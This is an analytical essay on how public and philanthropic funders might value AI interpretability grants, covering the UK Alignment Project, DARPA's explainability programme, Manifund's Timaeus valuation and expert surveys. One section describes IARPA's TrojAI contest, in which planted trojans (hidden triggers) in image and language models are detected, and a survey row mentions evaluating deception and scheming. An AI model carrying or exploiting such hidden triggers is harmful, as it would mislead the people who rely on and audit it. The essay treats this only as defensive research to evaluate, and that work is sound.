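Even an exact count of interpretability grants wouldn't give their share of the money, because grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Six interpretability grants would be 10% of the total number, but they could be worth anywhere from £300,000 to £6 million, or about 1% to 22% of a £27 million fund.

### What the partners paid for

The programme began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. Anthropic was among the original backers. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI.

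OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would increase the number of already vetted projects the programme could fund, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. If the average award was £450,000, the grant paid for about 12 extra projects, so its marginal return depends on how good the projects ranked roughly 49th to 60th were.

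OpenAI wanted to support ideas that developers have no special advantage in pursuing, and gave examples from complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. Interpretability research on the most advanced models fits that description less well. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that work needing full white-box access to the best models goes most smoothly inside a company. A public funder might therefore get more from interpretability research on open models, where outsiders can examine everything and publish what they find.

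A conflict of interest may also arise when developers help fund a programme run by an institute that tests their models. OpenAI's promise to stay out of selection partly addresses this. UK AISI could address more of it by publishing the scores and funder for each award, since the guidance lets funders use their own criteria.

### After the alignment researchers left

Irving left UK AISI in 2026 to move back to California for family reasons, but said he would continue to advise it. He and several colleagues from the alignment team then helped to found Resolution, originally called Sequent. Clark reported its launch that June in *Import AI 461*.

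The grant programme seems to have suffered more than the institute's own interpretability work. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* said the institute still expected to reopen applications that summer. By August, UK AISI's page for *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI gave no reason. The loss of people who had run the first round is a plausible one, but the timing doesn't prove it. Bloom's team, meanwhile, was advertising for staff.

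The 60 existing projects still need people to review their milestones and advise the researchers. A programme can lose much of its value, even with its funding intact, if the few people who understand the projects leave. A government institute may find it hard to keep such people, because Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was worth about £120 million at October 2026 exchange rates, more than four times the Alignment Project's fund.

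That month the British government set out about £600 million of AI funding. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the largest part was for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that the plan also expanded UK AISI's funding. Funding for interpretability depends first on how ministers divide the budget among risks, and then on how UK AISI divides its share among teams.

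### What the United States asked its agencies to do

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the Alignment Project launched a week after the White House called for similar funding. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, lead a programme to advance interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Its partners would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.

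The White House also wanted the forthcoming national plan for AI research to give these subjects priority. It proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, security weaknesses and other properties. It argued that officials can't safely use AI in defence and other life-and-death matters if they can't predict what it will do.

The Action Plan's recommendations came without a budget, a deadline or a measure of success, and it is unclear how much new money for interpretability had followed by late 2026. The NSF had already awarded $9 million to Northeastern University in 2024 for NDIF, the service that later helped to run the lie-detection contest with Schmidt Sciences. Federal interpretability spending after July 2025 may include payments that an agency promised before the plan existed, so crediting all of it to the plan could overstate the plan's effect.

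*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argues for much more funding. It is advocacy, written by a fellow in a programme that helps people promote policy ideas. The fellow thanks several people for their ideas, including the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, whose field would receive the money.

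According to the memo, the government wants to use AI for high-stakes work but can't justify relying on systems that nobody understands. Interpretability might help by making it easier to correct outdated facts in a model, remove secrets it has memorised, or block jailbreaks. The memo recommends that the government fund this research through grants, prizes and tax credits, because companies may neglect work with no immediate commercial return. It also recommends that the government work with developers on weaknesses that matter for national security, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI.

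The argument that companies will neglect basic research is reasonable, but it doesn't show that interpretability is the best use of public money. The fellow doesn't say how much to spend or compare the expected benefit with that of better testing or security. The purchasing proposal also needs a way to rank systems by how interpretable they are, which the fellow admits is currently difficult. Without a good ranking, a supplier could win contracts by attaching plausible explanations to its model's answers.

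One of the memo's less prominent suggestions is an advance market commitment, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody makes it. This could force officials to be more precise, because they would have to write down what an interpretability tool must do before promising to buy one. They would pay nothing if no tool met the specification, but a badly chosen specification could still attract years of work on the wrong problem.

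### What two earlier US programmes measured

Teams in DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, built systems that explained their decisions, for instance by highlighting part of an image. Most of this work would not count as mechanistic interpretability. To test whether the explanations helped users, the teams measured their satisfaction, trust and understanding of the system, and how well users did their tasks.

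In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported on studies with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough. Explanations that took too much effort to follow could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

If DARPA had measured only user satisfaction, explanations would have looked like a clear success. It also measured performance, which showed where they helped. Funders of interpretability tools for auditors could do the same, because auditors may like a tool that shows them named features and still find no more faults than they would without it.

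TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, had a numerical target. It dealt with trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. For example, a classifier might recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but read one with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on sets of models withheld from the teams, about half of which contained a trojan.

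For each model, a detector gave a probability that it contained a trojan. The score was the cross-entropy,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the detector gave to the truth about model i, and N is the number of models. A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. TrojAI's target was half of that, about 0.347, which a detector would reach by giving the truth a probability of 71% every time.

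This metric heavily penalizes overconfidence. If a detector assigns the correct answer a probability of only 0.1% on one model out of 20, that mistake adds 0.345 to the loss, which is almost all of the loss allowed. An official deciding whether to trust a model needs a detector whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty, so this metric is a better target than the number of correct answers.

The best detectors classified about nine in ten models correctly in some image-classifier rounds. Results varied with the type of model and trigger, and later rounds covered language models and other systems. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are triggers that work even though nobody planted them. These make false alarms hard to define, because a detector that finds one in a supposedly clean model loses points even though it has found a real weakness.

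The contest also rewarded a method that needs many labelled models to learn from. In 2024 Todd Huster and colleagues showed that a simple linear classifier, trained directly on the weights of many clean and poisoned models, worked remarkably well on many trojan-detection datasets. A developer with one new frontier model doesn't have hundreds of similar models with known trojans, so a low loss in the contest is weak evidence that the method would help.

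TrojAI's numerical target was still useful because it let outsiders see which methods worked under known conditions. IARPA could also change those conditions from round to round. A funder that wanted to reward more general methods could hold back an entire family of models and a new kind of trigger for testing, and base the next grant on the results.

### Trust and leadership as goals

British ministers have publicly stated much vaguer goals. When they launched the Alignment Project in 2025, they said solving alignment would maintain Britain's competitive edge and remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. In February 2026, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, they again spoke of public confidence and of Britain as a world leader.

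No result from the 60 projects could show that these goals had not been met. Ministers could credit the research for a rise in public trust in AI, or cite a fall as a reason to fund more of it. Leadership is even easier to claim, because Britain could call itself a leader when it announced the fund, before the researchers had started work.

More trust isn't always desirable. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its users accept 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. They accept 72 correct answers and reject 2 wrong ones, so they make 74 good decisions. Now suppose an interpretability tool helps them accept 76 of the correct answers and reject 14 of the wrong ones. They make 90 good decisions, although the total number of answers they accept falls from 90 to 82. Researchers who surveyed users about how often they follow the AI's advice would count this improvement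 as a loss of trust.

UK AISI could give ministers a more useful measure from its ordinary work. Each year it could report, without naming the models, how many it had examined with white-box methods before release, and in how many of them those methods had revealed a hidden ability or a serious fault that its best black-box tests had missed. If the second number stayed at zero for several years, officials would have to ask whether there had been nothing to find or the methods had failed to find it. Planting faults in a few test models would help them tell.

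## How to estimate the value of an extra dollar

UK AISI could learn what interpretability has contributed so far from a yearly count of serious faults that only white-box methods had found. But someone deciding where to put the next $10 million has to forecast what that money would add, which requires at least three guesses.

### Three probabilities and a cost

The extra money has to make it more likely that a working method exists by the time anybody needs it. Somebody then has to use the method on a model that matters, and it has to prevent a serious failure that other methods would have missed. So

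value per dollar = (r × u × f) / c,

where r is the rise in the chance that the method is ready in time, u is the chance that somebody uses it if it is ready, f is the chance that it then prevents such a failure, and c is the cost. Here is an example with invented numbers for $10 million:

| | r | u | f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Black-box testing | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.00048 |

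Interpretability comes out slightly ahead of black-box testing, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a failure. It is less likely to be ready and less likely to find a user, but more likely to catch something new. If f for interpretability is 0.05 instead of 0.1, its product drops to 0.00025 and black-box testing is almost twice as good. Any value below 0.096 reverses the ranking. Nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 9% chance here, so a funder with these numbers should treat the two as tied and try to learn more about the terms.

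The first term, r, is the hardest to estimate. A funder can ask how much sooner the work would finish with the money, and whether anyone else would pay for it. If there is a 60% chance that a developer would do the same work at the same speed anyway, r falls by 60%.

The evidence on whether developers use interpretability methods is better. Google DeepMind put probes into Gemini's defences, so developers clearly can find a use for a probe that needs little compute. They will be less likely to adopt a method that needs hours of human effort for each prompt. Before making a grant, a funder could also ask developers what false-alarm rate they would accept.

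The last term, f, is the chance that a failure other methods miss will occur, multiplied by the chance that the new tool catches it. The 0.10 might be 20% times 50%. Tests with planted faults, such as *AuditBench*, can help a funder estimate the tool's 50% chance of catching the failure, but they provide almost no evidence about the 20% chance that it occurs.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* contains an actual estimate built in much the same way, for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. For the project to work, regulators have to validate the scanner, countries with a lead problem have to use it, and those countries then have to remove lead from their paint. Coefficient Giving multiplied its best guesses together and expected the project to reduce the global burden of lead by 0.16%, or about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000. Researchers already know roughly how much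 harm lead does, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI models that conceal things. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests that estimating the catastrophic risk a project avoids is probably too complicated, and that evaluators should instead look at the steps on its path to impact. No funder appears to have published even an assessment of those steps for an interpretability grant.

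### Moving money until the returns are equal

The first $10 million in a field usually does more good than the fourth, because the best projects get money first. Continuing the invented example, this table gives the chances in 10,000 of preventing a failure:

| | First $10m | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Black-box testing | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

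A funder with $40 million should buy the four best items, which are the first two in each row, for a total of 18.2. Spending it all on black-box testing gives 15.2, and spending it all on interpretability gives 14.0, even though interpretability has the best first item. Moving a dollar from one field to the other improves the total whenever the dollar would do more good there. The funder can stop moving money when a dollar would do about as much good in either field.

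Coefficient Giving says it applies this rule across causes, shifting money until the expected impact of the "last dollar" is roughly equal. It also sets a minimum return. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, it halved that minimum in 2026, so it will now pay about $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. It developed this measure mainly for global health and says only that "similar principles" guide its other work. Still, a $10 million grant with a 0.0005 chance of success would meet the new minimum if success prevented the loss of 200 million years of healthy life, or 5 million deaths at 40 years per death. People who expect AI catastrophes on that scale can therefore justify grants with a very small chance of success, which is one reason to be careful about where the probabilities come from.

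The table leaves out interactions between the two fields. If black-box tests improve, fewer failures are left for interpretability to catch, and its f falls. Projects within a field can also fail together. If five teams each have an independent 2% chance of producing a working method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If all five depend on the same assumption about how models store concepts, that chance could be as low as 2%, and the last four grants would have added nothing. A funder who doubts the assumption would do better to fund a team that doesn't depend on it, even if that team looks somewhat weaker on its own.

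Short timelines mostly reduce the value of slow research. Suppose interpretability's r of 0.01 is the product of a 2% rise in the chance that the method ever works and a 50% chance that it arrives before the models that need it. If new evidence cuts the 50% to 25%, interpretability's value halves, while a black-box test that takes six months to build loses little value. But short timelines also make early money worth more. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

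Some funders should measure c in staff hours instead of dollars. At Coefficient Giving, for example, the scarce resource is programme officers' time. It said in a 2026 recruitment post that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If the interpretability grant took 100 hours to investigate and the black-box grant took 50, black-box testing would be worth almost twice as much per hour. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. In one case it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, which left little time to refine an estimate.

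### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Grantmakers more often discuss a project under three headings: how important the problem is, how neglected it is by other funders, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress more resources would bring. With suitable definitions, these multiply to give the marginal return:

The good done per extra dollar is the product of three ratios: (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

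The first bracket is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. An extra $10 million doubles the resources of a $10 million field but adds only 10% to a $100 million field.

In practice, people discuss the headings in words and don't multiply anything. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for junior grantmakers on a team that made more than $150 million of grants in 2025. Their possible tasks include preparing such write-ups and interviewing outside experts for them. Two of the four mentors used to do technical research, and both list interpretability as an interest. None of the team's write-ups on interpretability seems to be public. It would be particularly useful to see how the team assesses neglectedness, since interpretability looks crowded if one counts the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but much less so if one counts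 only researchers who can publish whatever they find.

### A survey of 53 experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), publicly ranks areas of AI reliability and security, including interpretability. Researchers rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The ranking multiplies the two average ratings and covers the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

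| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and similar behaviour | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Mechanistic understanding of models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 |
| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.3 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.6 |
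| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 |

Respondents preferred applied interpretability to foundational work, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2025 call. The survey closed on 4 March 2025, before Google DeepMind published its negative results, so respondents weren't reacting to them.

The ranking is uncertain, though. Of 515 people invited, 53 responded, and no more than eight rated any of the interpretability areas in the table. Raters agreed unusually well about applying interpretability but disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis. Based on the published variances, the 0.95-point gap in importance between those two areas is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. This check is rough because many of the same people probably rated both areas.

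The questions also leave out parts of the formula. The importance question is conditional on somebody implementing the solution, so it omits u. It also omits much of f, because it doesn't cover whether another method would have prevented the same harm. And a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a 2, so funders can't use the products to decide how many dollars to move. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional. IAPS nevertheless cited the survey when it recommended goals for the US government's 2025 AI research plan.

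### Forecasts attached to grants

Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups had an optional section for predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee reaches a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false.

He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Slides from Open Philanthropy split this into three parts:

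0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

The 0.004 is calibration error, which is tiny: events forecast at around 60% happened about 60% of the time. Forecasts above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. The 0.037 measures resolution, or how well staff distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and the best possible value was about 0.25. Resolution matters most when choosing between two grants. Prieto relays a possible explanation for the low resolution from his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who suggests that good resolution takes careful research into each question, while staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

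The person who made a prediction usually scored it too. None of the examples Prieto gives is about interpretability, and several concern hiring or other milestones. One example is a prediction, with 80% confidence, that Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. That is useful for planning, but it is a forecast of the funder's own opinion and could come true even if the research achieved nothing.

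### Reviews after the fact

A funder can also review its past grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, did this in a report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues discuss Logan Smith, an independent researcher whom the fund had paid $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find readable directions in language models around the same time that Anthropic published similar work.

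Linchuan Zhang, the main author, thought the SAE research by both groups was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field strongly objected, saying Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but said he lacked the expertise to judge. If the critic was right, the grant's r was close to zero, since the field would have had SAEs anyway. The grant may still have helped train people, as Zhang believes Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers. A year after the period he reviewed, Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority, so even a well-informed judgment from 2024 might have needed revising.

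The fund also paid $40,000 to turn research on steering into academic papers. Its managers worried that better steering could make AI more profitable and speed up AI development. A complete estimate would subtract that harm, which the formula above omits.

Reviews like this are rare. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, wrote on the charity funding platform Manifund that he knew of very little public analysis of the impact of AI safety organisations. He was commenting as a Manifund regrantor, an expert who gets a budget from donors and chooses which projects to fund. He acknowledged that the success of the projects he funds probably affects his future status as a regrantor.

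### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

Kidd was one of four regrantors who together gave about $143,000 in 2023 to the team that became Timaeus. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* argues that if Timaeus had been a startup, this stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million.

It reasons as follows. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits 20% of that, or $32 million, to Timaeus, and

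$32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53.

Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date. The idea comes from impact markets. *What happened to impact markets* describes the hope that charities could sell something like shares to early backers and later pass prize money on to them.

The calculation assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "shares" each year. If it sold 10% in 2023 for $599,700, the organisation was worth about $6 million, and if it sold 10% in 2026 for $32 million, it was worth $320 million. But selling new shares each year would have diluted the early backers. Sales of 10% in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have shrunk their stakes to 73% (0.9³) of their original size, and Manifund's stake would be worth about $5.6 million. If Timaeus sold more than about 12% a year, that stake would be worth less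 than the $5.2 million budget. Crediting Timaeus with 10% of Resolution instead of 20% would also halve the result.

The main problem is that the $32 million is a cost, and better accounting wouldn't fix that. Coefficient Giving has committed the money, but Resolution still has to turn it into safer AI, so it belongs in the formula's denominator, as part of c. If Coefficient Giving had a better use for the money, the early grant may have done harm by helping to attract it, yet Manifund's calculation would still give a 53-fold return. Startup investors also pay according to each other's confidence, but sales eventually test their judgment, whereas Timaeus has no customers to provide that test.

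Manifund's supporters could reply that Coefficient Giving's experts wouldn't have backed a bad team. Their backing is some evidence that the team is good, and how strong it is depends on how independently they judged. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a careful funder gives large grants to 60% of good teams and 20% of bad ones. A large grant then triples the odds that a team is good. A funder who just follows earlier backers is equally likely to support good and bad teams with the same backers, so its grant adds no information.

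Some of the funders in this case probably influenced each other. Manifund says that public comments from Kidd and Evan Hubinger, another regrantor, likely helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger philanthropic funder. Timaeus's co-founder Jesse Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the early support played a significant role. It isn't known how much weight Coefficient Giving gave to any of this. But Manifund's appeal to new donors for the 2026 programme uses another funder's confidence as evidence of Manifund's own impact, citing the Resolution grant as a success that helps to show the value of regranting.

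Manifund claims that this one grant would pay for all the others among the 331 counted in *Where regrantors give*. That weakens the objection that it simply chose the most successful grant. The argument would be a good one if the $7.6 million measured real benefits.

The 2023 application is a better basis for judging the grant. In it, the team asked for money to find out within six months whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training, was a viable research programme. The team also expected "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years".

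In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund in 2025, Richardson judged that the viability question had been "successfully answered in the affirmative". He pointed to papers, a conference, and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but didn't name a technique that a developer had used. He said he wasn't well placed to judge the agenda himself and gave weight to respected researchers' endorsements. Timaeus also said that its research had validated the approach, in a later application titled *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The experts in the IAPS survey were less enthusiastic and ranked the area 50th.

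Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found other money anyway, and that Manifund's grant let Timaeus start several months sooner. This is a believable claim about r. To value the grant, Manifund would need to estimate what those months of research were worth.

### The case against explicit metrics

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* defends grants that will probably fail, which could be taken as a reason not to put numbers on research like this. A 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives is worth as much as saving 500 for certain, and a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research contributed to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving about a billion lives. Coefficient Giving backed David Baker's work on protein design from 2017, when his plan to use machine learning was unproven, and he shared a Nobel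 Prize in 2024. A funder who demanded strong evidence at the start might have funded neither.

Rare successes also make a track record hard to interpret. If 2% of grants succeed, a portfolio of 20 will contain no successes about two-thirds of the time, so a funder who sees 20 failures has learned very little about whether its strategy works.

Delays also make the estimate harder, because basic research can take decades to become useful. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because forecasters had often stated them too vaguely to check. Researchers who know which measure is used to judge their work will also work towards it, as SAE researchers did with reconstruction scores. Coefficient Giving admits that its models can overvalue what is easy to measure and undervalue basic research.

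These are good reasons not to make every grant depend on a score, but they don't rule out writing predictions down, and Coefficient Giving doesn't claim that they do. It says it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, and its staff forecast the odds and track the results. A funder can also keep a prediction private until someone scores it, so the grantee can't distort her work to meet it.

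For a $2 million grant to develop a new way of reading activations, a programme officer might record a 30% chance that a group outside the team uses the method within two years, and a 5% chance that within four years it finds a planted fault that the best black-box audit missed. She might add a stopping condition that the funder won't renew the grant if no outside group has used the method after three years, unless somebody makes a new case for it. A colleague who had no part in the grant should score the forecasts.

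The low odds are compatible with hits-based giving, since a 5% chance of success may be well worth $2 million. The outcome of one grant can't show whether its forecast was accurate, but a funder that made 60 grants with 5% forecasts should expect about three successes. If the forecasts were accurate and the grants were independent, the chance of no successes would be 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%.
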